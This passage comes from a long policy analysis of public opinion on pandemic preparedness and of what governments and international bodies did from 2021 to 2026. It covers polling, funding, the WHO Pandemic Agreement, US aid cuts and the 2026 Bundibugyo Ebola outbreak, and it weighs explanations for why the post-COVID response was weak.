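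Most Republicans expected a new outbreak, but only a third were worried about a pandemic. The questions covered different events and periods, which explains some of the gap. People can also expect an outbreak without fearing it, especially if they believe the response to the last one did more harm than the disease.

KFF (2026), a health policy research group, polled Americans in late June 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in central Africa. It found that 40% thought the government was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020, and 34% thought it was more prepared. In January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office, 26% had said it was less prepared, including 27% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans. By June 2026, the gap between the parties in the share giving that answer had grown from zero to 53 points.

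Democrats had grounds for their falling confidence, since the new administration had cut foreign aid and public health programmes. But over the same period the share of Republicans who thought the government more prepared rose from 44% to 56%, although they could see the same cuts. Both groups' answers probably reflect their opinion of whoever is in power as well as what they know about stockpiles and laboratories.

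### What people say they would pay

PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network, which both campaign for pandemic preparedness, commissioned the most detailed poll on funding it, the *National Poll on American Attitudes Toward U.S. Government Investments in Pandemic Preparedness* (2023). YouGov surveyed 2,000 Americans in January 2023 and found that 66% supported federal funding for preparedness and 46% supported spending on preparedness in other countries.

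The headline figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Respondents were asked whether the federal government "should fund" preparedness, and someone content with the existing budget could say yes. They had also just answered questions about their own losses from COVID-19. Later in the survey, 50% supported the White House plan for an extra $88 billion over five years, after reading in the same question that the response to COVID-19 had cost $14 trillion.

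The poll also asked how much people would give each year, if they could pay directly, for a reliable system to detect and stop outbreaks. After PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network removed 183 answers that were implausible or impossible to check against income, the mean was $580 and the median $25. A few huge offers account for most of the difference. The largest, $240,000, adds about $132 to the mean by itself. More than a third of the respondents whose answers were kept offered nothing.

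Multiplied by 144 million taxpayers, the mean offer comes to $83.5 billion a year and the median offer to $3.6 billion. The median is the better guide to what voters would accept. Spread equally, the White House plan would have cost each taxpayer about $122 a year. Among people who offered something, the typical offer was $100, and fewer than a third of all respondents offered as much as an equal share. Yet half of the sample supported the plan. Federal taxes fall more heavily on the rich, so many supporters would have paid less than $122. People may also be willing to pay a tax that everybody pays but unwilling to give voluntarily while others give nothing. Nobody had to pay what they offered, however, and stated offers of this kind usually exceed real payments.

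PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network also estimated which people were more likely to support federal funding. The table converts their results into odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that people with a characteristic had twice the odds of supporting the funding as similar people without it.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Knew someone who became seriously ill | 1.4 |
| Knew someone who died | 1.3 |
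| Suffered worse mental health | 2.0 |
| Became more separated from family or friends | 1.7 |
| Suffered economic stress | 0.8 |
| Became ill themselves | 0.5 |
| Democrat | 3.8 |
| Republican | 0.7 |

For someone who would otherwise have a 66% chance of supporting funding, knowing a person who became seriously ill raises the chance to about 74%, while having been ill oneself lowers it to about 50%. The lower support among people who had been ill fits near-miss experiments, which suggest that surviving a danger can be reassuring. Another explanation is that people who thought little of the danger took fewer precautions and may have been more likely to fall ill.

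According to the poll's summary, personal loss was driving concern about preparedness. The analysis cannot establish that, because people who already took COVID-19 seriously may have been more inclined to report harm from it. The two organisations also tested a longer list of characteristics and kept the ones that predicted support in the same data, which tends to exaggerate their importance. Bechtel and Mannino found no link between living through a disaster and support for preparedness. Party predicted support more strongly than any experience in the table. A Democrat's odds of supporting preparedness were between five and six times those of a Republican with the same experiences.

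Newer polling suggests support has grown. In March 2025, 50% of Americans told YouGov the country should do more to prepare for future pandemics, up from 35% in June 2024, and 4% wanted it to do less. No new pandemic began in those nine months, but the presidency changed hands. More preparation was favored by 71% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans. If the rise depends on who is president, it may reverse after the next election.

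### Trust and vaccines

Axios reports that trust in the public health institutions that would handle the next pandemic fell during COVID-19 and never fully recovered, despite a recent improvement among Republicans. In the Axios-Ipsos poll of early 2025, 62% of Americans trusted the CDC, including 86% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans. In the same poll, 53% of Americans believed that public health officials had lied about how well vaccines and masks prevented the virus from spreading.

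People who lost trust in health agencies were also updating on experience, whether or not their conclusions were right. Official advice on masks reversed in the spring of 2020, and vaccines prevented infection less well than early statements implied. A person who trusted health agencies completely in 2019 had good reason to trust them somewhat less by 2022. The belief that officials lied is less well supported, because much of the advice changed in response to new evidence and changes in the virus. But someone who holds that belief can expect another pandemic and still oppose giving those officials more money without contradicting themselves.

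Vaccination shows the same division. In February 2025, 66% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans told Gallup they had received a COVID-19 vaccine in the past six months. More Republicans, 38%, had received a flu vaccine, so the gap is partly specific to COVID-19 vaccines. Among people without a recent COVID-19 vaccination, 21% gave safety as their main reason, 16% believed they already had antibodies, and 15% did not expect serious illness. Recovering from an infection could have led people to either of these last two beliefs, which together account for nearly a third of the group.

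Gallup's overall figure for recent vaccination, 46%, is far above the 17% in the Axios-Ipsos poll. The Axios-Ipsos poll asked only about the past three months, which misses most of the autumn, when many people get vaccinated, but such a large gap is still a reason not to rely on either number. About a third of adults in the Axios-Ipsos poll thought that a booster posed a large or moderate risk to their health. A new vaccine, even one developed quickly, would protect fewer people if that many were afraid to take it.

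The backlash has limits, however. More than 70% of respondents in the same poll opposed ending vaccine requirements for schoolchildren. In the YouGov poll from April 2025, 78% said that developing a vaccine should be the government's top priority, or one of several, in a new pandemic. A month earlier, only 43% had told YouGov that they would favour requiring people to be vaccinated. Americans disagree much more about compulsion than about the vaccine itself. Views of the restrictions of 2020 had even improved. The share who thought that closing schools had been right rose from 51% to 60% in a year, and 58% would favour requiring masks in another serious pandemic.

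### Which of the three moved

People's actions changed the most during the pandemic and then reverted the most. Households took many more precautions in 2020 and 2021 than afterwards, and there is no good evidence that they were better prepared in 2023 than before COVID-19. Beliefs about the danger seem to have lasted longer. In 2025, most Americans still expected a major outbreak, but there are no earlier answers to the same questions, so it is unclear how much of that expectation came from COVID-19. The Norwegian surveys, which have an earlier measurement, found only a small rise.

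Support for preparedness is widespread, but most people would pay little for it themselves, and since 2024 that support has become harder to separate from party loyalty. A politician could reasonably conclude from these polls that spending on preparedness would meet little organised public opposition, and that they would lose few votes by cutting it.

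## What governments and international bodies did from 2021 to 2026

While COVID-19 was still spreading, governments announced larger preparedness programmes than any before. In March 2022 the White House asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years, but Congress approved none of it. The request included $40 billion to develop and make vaccines, drugs and tests, $28 billion for the CDC and $12.1 billion for medical research. The rest was for the drug regulator and for health security abroad.

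### Promises and money

The table sets that plan beside a European, a global and a British programme.

| Programme | Sum sought | Approved or pledged | Spent, awarded or budgeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House plan (2022) | $88.2 billion over five years | Nothing | Nothing |
| HERA, the EU's health emergency authority (2021) | €6 billion for 2022–27 | €6 billion, before a 2024 cut to its main health programme | About €3.3 billion budgeted for 2022–24 |
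| Pandemic Fund, at the World Bank (2022) | Help in filling a gap of $10.5 billion a year | About $3 billion by late 2024 | $885 million awarded by October 2024 |
| High-security laboratories at Harlow, England | £530 million in 2015, £3.2 billion by 2023 | An initial £250 million in 2025 | About £400 million by October 2023 |

When the European Commission launched HERA, it advertised nearly €30 billion in funding, but €24 billion of that was for other programmes, much of it for ordinary health systems. HERA's yearly budget fell from €1.3 billion in 2022 to €722 million in 2024, partly because the early budgets included emergency purchases. In February 2024 EU leaders also took €1 billion from the health programme that provides much of HERA's funding, to help pay for other priorities such as aid to Ukraine. HERA's most useful purchase may be a contract worth about €160 million a year that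 keeps several vaccine factories ready to make up to 325 million doses a year in an emergency.

The Pandemic Fund gives grants to poorer countries for laboratories, surveillance and health workers. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that these countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad. In its first two years of grants, the fund awarded about 4% of that. It reported that its grants had attracted several times as much money from other sources, though some of that would surely have been spent anyway. The largest pledge in its second appeal, up to $667 million from the United States, depended on Congress and on what other donors gave.

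The planned Harlow laboratories would replace ageing British sites that handle the most dangerous germs. The plan is older than COVID-19, and the pandemic did not speed it up. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, found in 2024 that the expected cost had risen sixfold. The government recommitted to the site in 2025 and expects to finish the laboratories in 2038. Britain also paid for most of a new vaccine manufacturing centre near Oxford, then sold it in 2022 before it opened, and the buyer soon stopped work on it.

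Many of the failures people describe as cuts were proposals that Congress never adopted, including the $88.2 billion plan, a $65 billion version from 2021 and a $20 billion version from 2023. Congress also let the 2006 preparedness act expire in September 2023 and dropped a renewal from a spending bill in December 2024, though most of the programmes under the act continued because Congress funds them separately each year. In 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic policy, but the next administration left it almost unstaffed.

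The real cuts removed existing funding or facilities, such as EU health money and the British vaccine centre. American cuts since 2025 have been much larger.

### What the Independent Panel asked for

The WHO's member states had asked for an outside review in May 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported a year later. It called February 2020 a lost month, in which many governments waited to see what would happen.

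| Recommendation, May 2021 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A pandemic treaty within six months | Adopted in May 2025, but not yet open for signature |
| A facility raising $5–10 billion a year, able to release $50–100 billion in a crisis | A much smaller Pandemic Fund, with no comparable crisis reserve |
| Members' fees covering two thirds of the WHO's basic budget | An agreement in 2022 to reach half by 2030–31 |
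| WHO power to publish outbreak news and send investigators without a government's prior approval | Not granted |
| A council of heads of state and government to keep attention on pandemics | Never created |

In May 2022, Clark and Sirleaf concluded that the world would face a new threat with largely the same tools and institutions it had in December 2019. In *No Time to Gamble*, published in June 2024, they acknowledged some progress but thought it was far too slow and the funding far too small. Both had reason to defend their own plan, and a treaty within six months was never realistic. Still, the table supports them on funding and on the WHO's powers, the two areas where governments would have had to give something up.

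### The amended regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

Governments found it easier to amend existing law. The International Health Regulations oblige almost every country to report dangerous outbreaks. In June 2024 the WHO's members agreed to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and to create a committee to help countries comply. The amendments took effect in September 2025, though the United States had rejected them that July.

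The new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, took longer. Formal talks began in early 2022 and missed their deadline of May 2024. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries were in favour, none were against and 11 abstained. The agreement commits its members to plan for outbreaks, strengthen surveillance and spread vaccine production more widely. It also states that the WHO cannot order lockdowns or vaccine mandates, a power that opponents had often claimed the agreement would grant.

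The negotiators left the hardest question to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under it, countries that find a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, donating at least half of that share. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect.

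Poorer countries have good reasons to want firm commitments in return for sharing samples and information. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 after learning that a company had used one to make a vaccine that Indonesians were unlikely to get. Four years of talks then produced a deal that covers only influenza. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant, and other countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa.

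The dispute is largely about how tightly to control genetic data. A company that can download a virus's sequence from an open database doesn't need the physical sample, so it has little reason to promise anything in return. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an African proposal to keep samples and data under the control of countries or regions. Manufacturers would have to sign one contract for access and another, with the WHO, for sharing benefits. Pakistan argued that finding a sequence online is no substitute for lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get back. But every extra contract could delay scientists in the first days of an outbreak.

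The annex missed its first deadline in May 2026, and by autumn negotiators had still not settled which germs it should cover. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), they were also still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and who would oversee the system. Some delegations saw no reason to hurry, given the stakes. After another round in November, member states reaffirmed that they wanted to finish by the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). As of December 2026, the annex is unfinished and the agreement does not yet bind any country.

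### The UN meeting of September 2026

Leaders and ministers met at the United Nations on 25 September 2026 expecting to approve a declaration on pandemics by consensus. The American representative refused, objecting to "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus" and to the text's references to the unfinished annex. Fletcher reports in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* (2026) that the European Union also had reservations about language on overriding drug patents in emergencies, and that Italy thought the recent WHO agreements intruded on national sovereignty. The meeting closed without adopting anything, but the WHO issued a statement the same day titled *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026).

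On 12 October the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 153 votes to 3, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against it, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained. The declaration is not binding, so the countries that voted for it took on no legal obligations.

### The United States since January 2025

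President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In the order, he accused the organisation of mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and giving in to political pressure from its members, and complained that the United States paid far more than China. The withdrawal took effect a year later.

The Independent Panel had also criticised the WHO for reacting too slowly and depending too much on what governments chose to tell it, but it recommended giving the organisation more money and power. Critics of the withdrawal say the United States has lost influence over the WHO and easy access to its outbreak reports. The WHO lost a member that had provided about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, and it cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth.

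The administration also froze most foreign aid in January 2025. By March it had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the American aid agency, and it closed the agency that July. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the cancelled programmes had not served American interests, or had even harmed them. In a new global health strategy in September 2025, the administration argued that too much money went to contractors and overheads and that aid had made countries dependent. It promised direct agreements with governments and continued help in containing outbreaks. Critics replied that the cuts came months before the replacement and had ended projects to track animal viruses and train laboratory staff in places where new diseases often emerge.

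In March 2025, the US health department announced plans to shrink its staff from 82,000 to 62,000, which it said would save $1.8 billion a year. It also cancelled roughly $11.4 billion in state and local grants on the grounds that the pandemic was over. State and local health departments had come to rely on the grants for laboratories and disease tracking that their regular budgets did not cover. The end of the pandemic was a fair argument for ending emergency money, but the cancellation gave health departments no time to find other funds. In May, a federal judge blocked the grant cuts in 23 states and the District of Columbia. Congress kept the CDC's 2026 funding roughly level, although the president's budget would have cut it by about half.

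In August 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, began closing 22 federal projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that let the body make a piece of the virus, so manufacturers can redesign them within days. Kennedy said they did not protect well against upper-airway infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and he moved money towards vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses. Protection against catching COVID-19 did fade within months, but protection against severe illness and death, which matters most in a pandemic, lasted much longer. Making influenza vaccine in eggs takes about six months, which is why the vaccine came late in the 2009 pandemic.

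The department had already withdrawn up to $766 million in funding from Moderna, intended mainly for a bird flu vaccine. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine research, offered Moderna up to $54 million for that vaccine's final trials. Other funders can therefore continue some of this work, though with much less money.

### What was gained, and what has lasted

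Scientists now know they can make a vaccine for a new virus in under a year, which many experts doubted in early 2020. In 2021, G7 leaders endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for approval within 100 days of identifying a threat. CEPI, which leads much of this work, asked donors for $3.5 billion in 2022 and received pledges of about $1.5 billion at its main conference. This gain looks secure even though American funding has fallen, because no single government can take away the knowledge and factories that already exist.

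Vaccine factories have lasted where somebody promised to buy their products. Britain, Canada and Australia each signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna, and all three now have a working mRNA plant. In South Africa, the company Aspen prepared to make its own brand of COVID-19 vaccine but had not received a single order by the spring of 2022. Moderna shelved a planned factory in Kenya in 2024, citing weak demand. To deal with weak demand, the vaccine alliance Gavi launched a scheme that will pay African manufacturers up to $1.2 billion over ten years. A WHO-backed centre in Cape Town has taught mRNA methods to partners in more than a dozen countries. The African Union wants the continent to make 60% of its own vaccines by 2040, up from about 1% when the pandemic began.

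Surveillance also improved. People shed many viruses in their stools, so health agencies can detect a spreading disease in sewage even when nobody gets tested. The CDC began a national wastewater programme in September 2020, and it now covers a large part of the population. In 2025 the administration proposed cutting the programme's funding from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Wastewater monitoring is more secure in Europe, because a 2024 EU law on sewage treatment requires member states to organise it for public health. The WHO found that the share of countries able to sequence viral genes rose from 54% to 68% between March 2021 and January 2022. However, sequencing requires costly chemicals and trained staff, so the number of countries able to do it is a poor measure of how much they still do.

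Several countries investigated their own performance. Britain's public inquiry found in its first report, in July 2024, that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It had planned for influenza and assumed that it could not stop the virus from spreading. The inquiry also found that officials had completed only 8 of the 22 recommendations from a 2016 exercise before COVID-19 arrived. In the autumn of 2025 Britain held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far. The unfinished recommendations from 2016 are a good reason to judge Pegasus by what officials do with its results.

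Australia moved fastest from an inquiry to a new institution. The inquiry reported in October 2024, and a permanent Australian Centre for Disease Control opened on 1 January 2026. Japan merged two research bodies into a new institute for health security in April 2025. The United States never held a national inquiry like the one that followed the 11 September attacks. Senators from both parties had proposed one, but Congress left it out of the pandemic preparedness law it passed in December 2022.

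### Ebola in 2026: finding the outbreak

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared its 17th Ebola outbreak, in the north-eastern province of Ituri. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, which is rarer than the related Zaire virus that causes most Ebola epidemics. Scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007, but there was no approved vaccine or treatment for it.

The virus spread unnoticed for weeks. On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in a mining area, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). A provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola kit, and all came back negative because the kit detects only the Zaire virus. The national laboratory in Kinshasa then found an Ebola-type virus in eight samples, and sequencing identified the species.

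WHO described a "critical four-week detection gap", though the dates it gave, 25 April and 14 May, are less than three weeks apart. Reuters (2026) reported on 20 May that WHO officials thought the outbreak had begun about two months earlier, which would make the gap longer than either figure. It also reported that medical staff had at first failed to send the negative samples for further testing.

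Sequencing therefore worked once the right laboratory had the samples. The earlier failures were at a clinic where fever usually means malaria and a laboratory that had the wrong test. Nuzzo (2026) similarly concludes in *Known pathogen, unprepared system* that suitable tests existed, but nobody had built a system to use them in time. Nuzzo recommends tests that cover whole families of viruses, because a country that plans for one virus at a time will miss related ones. In October the WHO's intelligence centre in Berlin, another product of COVID-19, set a goal of detecting new threats within 24 hours. Meeting that goal in Ituri would have meant finding the outbreak weeks earlier.

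### Speed and vaccines

After confirmation, international bodies moved much faster than they had in West Africa in 2014. The WHO's director-general declared an emergency the next day, becoming the first to do so before consulting the expert committee. When the committee met, it used the amended regulations to specify that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

| Days after laboratory confirmation | West Africa, 2014 | Congo, 2026 |
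|---|---|---|
| WHO declares an emergency | 138 | 1 |
| First human trial of a vaccine designed for the virus begins | 163 | 69 or fewer |
| First efficacy trial of any vaccine begins | 365 | 164 |
| A vaccine designed for the virus enters an efficacy trial | 365 | 199 |

Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) reported the start of human testing on 23 July. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) reported that the first dose in the larger trial, which tests whether vaccines prevent the disease, was given on 26 October. The trial began with Ervebo, the existing vaccine against Zaire ebolavirus, which might give some protection against Bundibugyo. On 30 November researchers added a vaccine from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, according to CEPI's *First vaccine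 designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). An mRNA vaccine from Moderna had also reached the DRC by then.

That is about twice as fast as in 2014, but it still missed the 100-day target by a wide margin. By day 100, in late August, nobody had started to test whether any vaccine worked in this outbreak.

Jimenez and Nsofor (2026), in *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years*, blame the lack of a vaccine on a failure to invest. In June CEPI committed about $62 million to three vaccine candidates, around 2% of what donors had pledged to fight the outbreak by October. This seems to support their argument, but the comparison relies on hindsight, because the two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks had caused roughly 200 cases between them and many other viruses looked at least as dangerous. It would be fairer to count the cost of preparing for all the likely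 threats. In 2018 Gouglas and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* that taking at least one vaccine through early human trials for each of 11 epidemic diseases would cost $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion, about as much as donors pledged for this one outbreak.

### Money, contacts and the toll

The Independent Panel had wanted a reserve that could pay out at once. Without one, responders had to appeal for money while the epidemic grew. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, first asked for $319 million, then $518 million and, by late June, $1.4 billion, according to Xinhua's *1.4 bln USD needed to finance Ebola response* (2026). By then donors had pledged $910 million but released only about $118 million, or 13%. Xinhua's *Africa CDC calls for urgent Ebola funding as cases spread* (2026) reported that by late October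 donors had pledged around $3 billion and released 35% of it. About $1 billion had therefore arrived after five months, most of it after the best chance of containing the outbreak had passed.

Without a vaccine, stopping Ebola depends on finding everyone a patient may have infected. On 21 July, Africa CDC's director said that the 2,423 confirmed cases should have led to about 97,000 contacts, or 40 per case. Health workers had identified about 10,000, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC renews appeal for 1.4 bln USD to contain Ebola outbreak* (2026). Forty is a rule of thumb, but even with 20 contacts per case, they would have missed about four in five. By the autumn, teams were following up 79–84% of listed contacts each week, against a target of 95%, but these percentages exclude contacts who were never listed.

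WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) puts the country's latest toll at 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. Only the West African epidemic of 2014–16, with about 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths, was larger. The outbreak has stopped accelerating, with confirmed cases rising by about 79 a day between late July and late October and by about 69 a day since then, although these counts depend on how many people get tested. The virus was still spreading in 44 of the 69 affected health zones. Africa CDC and the WHO want another $1.58 billion to last until May 2027.

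Uganda did much better. It confirmed its first case, a man who had come from Congo, on the same day that Congo declared its outbreak. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) credits fast action by health officials. Uganda had dealt with another rare Ebola virus in 2022 and again in early 2025, so recent experience may have helped. It also had only a few cases to trace and no war in the affected area. The danger remained after Uganda ended its outbreak. In October, a woman who had flown in from Uganda became Nigeria's first confirmed case.

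Many people suspected that American aid cuts had delayed detection of the Ebola outbreak in Congo, but in May the WHO's director-general said it was too early to tell. The timing fits, and Reuters found first responders without masks, painkillers or motorcycles for tracing contacts. But Congo had ended another Ebola outbreak in December 2025, well after the main cuts, with only 64 cases. That outbreak was in Kasai, far from the fighting in the east, and the Zaire virus that caused it has a standard test and a vaccine. In 2012 Congo had also stopped a Bundibugyo outbreak at 59 cases without a vaccine. Late detection and armed conflict in Ituri could therefore explain much of the difference, and the cuts probably made both harder to overcome. The United States sent money once the outbreak was known, starting with $13 million and announcing another $112 million by the end of May.

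## Explanations for the weak follow-through, tested against the evidence

Rendall (2024), in *Pandemic apathy*, found that none of the usual reasons why people neglect a catastrophic risk fits pandemics. People may neglect a danger because it has never happened, as with nuclear war, because it develops slowly, as with climate change, or because they forget it, as with floods. COVID-19 had happened recently and spread across the world within weeks, and everybody had lived through it. If anything, Rendall expected people to exaggerate the danger, as they did with terrorism after September 2001.

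The dates support Rendall's claim about memory. The White House sent Congress its 2022 plan weeks after a wave that killed more than 2,000 Americans a day at its height. Members of Congress had not forgotten the pandemic when they turned the plan down. Fading memory may have made later cuts easier, but a full explanation has to cover both the refusals of 2021 and 2022 and the American cuts since 2025, which may have different causes.

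### Fatigue

Rendall compared COVID-19 to Brexit, which dominated British politics for so long that even people who want to rejoin the European Union are reluctant to reopen the subject. One reader replied that the public might be too traumatised to think about pandemics. If so, the people the pandemic hurt most should be the least interested in preparing for another. The PAX sapiens poll is evidence against this, since people whose mental health had suffered had twice the odds of supporting federal funding. But answering a pollster takes little thought, so someone could support the funding and still avoid thinking about pandemics.

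American politicians still discuss the COVID-19 pandemic. In the summer of 2026, senators questioned Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious disease scientist, about decisions from 2020 and 2021. In CIDRAP's *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm complained that the hearing repeated familiar arguments and hardly touched on how to prepare for the next pandemic.

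Spending fatigue has somewhat better support as an explanation. Peter (2025) asked an online forum, *Has anyone done research on why Covid-19 didn't become a bigger warning*. A commenter called Sanjay, who had talked to people closer to the US government, replied that officials were painfully aware of how much they had already spent and that many other priorities had been waiting. This account is second-hand, but it fits the refusals of 2021 and 2022. If it is right, interest should return once those other priorities have been addressed, but in September 2026 Cullinan still saw little interest among world leaders in protecting against pandemics.

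### No villain, and dull remedies

Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, asked why the United States had responded so aggressively to terrorism and done so little about climate change. The Iraq War alone cost the country more than the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on greenhouse gases, was expected to. Sunstein argued that Americans roughly compared costs and benefits, and that fighting terrorism seemed to offer large benefits soon at an acceptable cost. Vivid memories, outrage and short-sightedness influenced the comparison, as did "probability neglect", the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. Rendall draws on Sunstein's further point that people could associate terrorism with a particular person, Osama bin Laden, which made them angrier and more afraid.

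The best evidence for this view is the surge in American biodefence spending after the anthrax letters of 2001, though fear of another attack could explain it as well as anger does. The Dutch built their sea defences after a storm, so having someone to blame isn't necessary.

Many Americans blamed COVID-19 on a laboratory in Wuhan, and The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes virologists facing a crackdown on their research as a result. In May 2025 President Trump ordered stricter control of "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make a virus more infectious or more deadly. Anger at a culprit did lead to action, but the action was aimed at the people blamed. Safer laboratories would make a pandemic less likely, so the order counts as preparedness if it is enforced. According to Infection Control Today (2026), the national board that advises on such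 research had only 5 of its 25 voting members in February 2026 and had not met since November 2024.

Sunstein predicted that Americans would support major steps on climate change only if the steps looked cheap or if something, perhaps a salient incident, showed Americans that they had much to gain fairly soon. COVID-19 was about as salient as an incident can be, yet major steps on pandemic preparedness did not follow. This is consistent with his prediction, because voters could learn from COVID-19 how bad a pandemic is and still expect the benefits of preparing to arrive decades later.

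Rendall's favourite explanation is boredom. Hunting terrorists was more exciting than improving ventilation or monitoring the spread of disease between cows and farmworkers. Vaccine research has attracted money more easily than health department salaries have, but lobbying could explain that. The White House tried to make preparedness exciting in 2021, when a senior official likened a $65 billion plan to the Apollo moon missions, according to a Vox article quoted in *Human survival is a policy choice*. Congress was not persuaded. Boredom also doesn't explain why dike inspections and airport security queues, which are dull too, have lasted for decades.

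### No credit for prevention

According to a commenter on Rendall's post, politicians told someone working on pandemics that nobody would notice if they prevented one, but they would be blamed if one happened anyway. This is hearsay, but Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward disaster relief and ignore preparedness spending supports it. The incentive exists before and after every disaster, so it explains why governments neglect preparation in general. A catastrophe would change that only if it changed how people vote.

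The defeat of the American plan fits this account well. In 2021 the White House asked for an initial $30 billion for preparedness as part of a large domestic spending package. Democrats could pass the package without Republican votes, but they had to shrink it to satisfy their own most cautious senators. They cut the preparedness money to a few billion dollars and then removed it entirely. One lobbyist reportedly said that party leaders had asked members of Congress for their top three priorities, and that few or none had named pandemics.

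A commenter on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, had spoken to a former official and concluded that supporters of preparedness had enough influence in this episode to get the money proposed but not enough to defend it against competing interests. Public inattention makes that defence harder. KFF found that even during the large Ebola epidemic of 2026, much of the American public had yet to form an opinion of the government's response.

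### Reformers who started late

David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, gave Peter a different answer. Manheim thinks global health security organisations concentrated on stopping the spread of COVID-19 and only began to look past it around mid-2021. By the time anyone was seriously considering a pandemic treaty, "the window had closed". Manheim blames much of this on a shortage of capacity, but also calls it a strategic failure.

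Birkland's research on focusing events supports the idea that disasters tend to change policy when somebody has a proposal ready. Money was also much easier to get early in the pandemic. The American Rescue Plan, a $1.9 trillion relief law passed in March 2021, included one-time funding of about $7.7 billion for public health workers and $1.75 billion for sequencing and surveillance. Reformers with a finished bill might have been able to attach permanent funding to that law.

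The treaty's dates fit less well. More than 20 national leaders publicly called for a treaty in March 2021, and the Independent Panel delivered a full list of reforms that May. The World Health Assembly adopted the treaty in 2025, so the opportunity for reform had not closed completely. In the discussion of Soares's essay, another commenter noted that activists in other fields expect major legislation to take six to ten years. Governments may have only a year or two to secure large sums but much longer to change rules, which would explain why they amended the health regulations in 2024 but did not create the crisis reserve that the panel wanted.

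### Party

In an October 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 9,593 American adults, 72% thought the pandemic had done more to drive the country apart than to bring it together (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, *5 Years Later*, 2025). In a YouGov poll five years on, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that COVID-19 had changed their travel habits (60% to 44%) and their hobbies or interests (46% to 28%). In the PAX sapiens poll, party predicted support for preparedness better than any experience of the disease did.

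Party division cannot explain the failure of 2021, when Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress and dropped the funding themselves. Sanjay also did not recall hearing that polarisation was an important reason. American partisanship does not explain why Britain sold its vaccine centre or why European leaders cut the programme that funds HERA. It is a much better explanation of events in the United States since January 2025.

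### Survivors who felt reassured

Near-miss experiments suggest that survivors may feel reassured, and in the PAX sapiens poll people who had been ill with COVID-19 were less likely to support preparedness. Other surveys seem to point the other way, but their findings are about how likely people thought infection was, and reassurance depends mostly on how bad they expect the illness to be. *Emotions, preventive measures, and risk perception in post-emergency COVID-19*, a study of Italian university staff, found that those who had already had COVID-19 thought infection more likely than others did. Dutch homeowners gave similar answers in 2020. The Italian survey's other question was about how severe the current spread of the disease was, not how ill respondents expected to become. The main direct evidence that recovery made people less interested in preparing is therefore one regression from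 a poll that campaigners commissioned.

### How people remember their own fear

*Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) reports four studies of 10,776 people in 11 countries. Researchers had surveyed many of the same people during the pandemic, so the team could check their memories against their earlier answers, which most surveys that ask people about 2020 cannot do.

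In late 2022, researchers asked 1,644 German adults to recall answers they had given in the summer of 2020 or the following winter. The questions covered perceived risk, trust in the government and in science, mask wearing, and whether the restrictions were exaggerated. People's memories leaned strongly towards what they thought in late 2022. On a scale from 1 to 7, vaccinated people had originally put their chance of infection at 3.68 on average but remembered it as 4.30, a small to moderate difference of 0.41 standard deviations.

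The exaggeration was larger among people who identified strongly with being vaccinated, for instance by saying they were proud of it. Among unvaccinated people, those who identified most strongly with their choice remembered the lowest risk. Simple forgetting would make memories less accurate, but it would not push the two groups in opposite directions.

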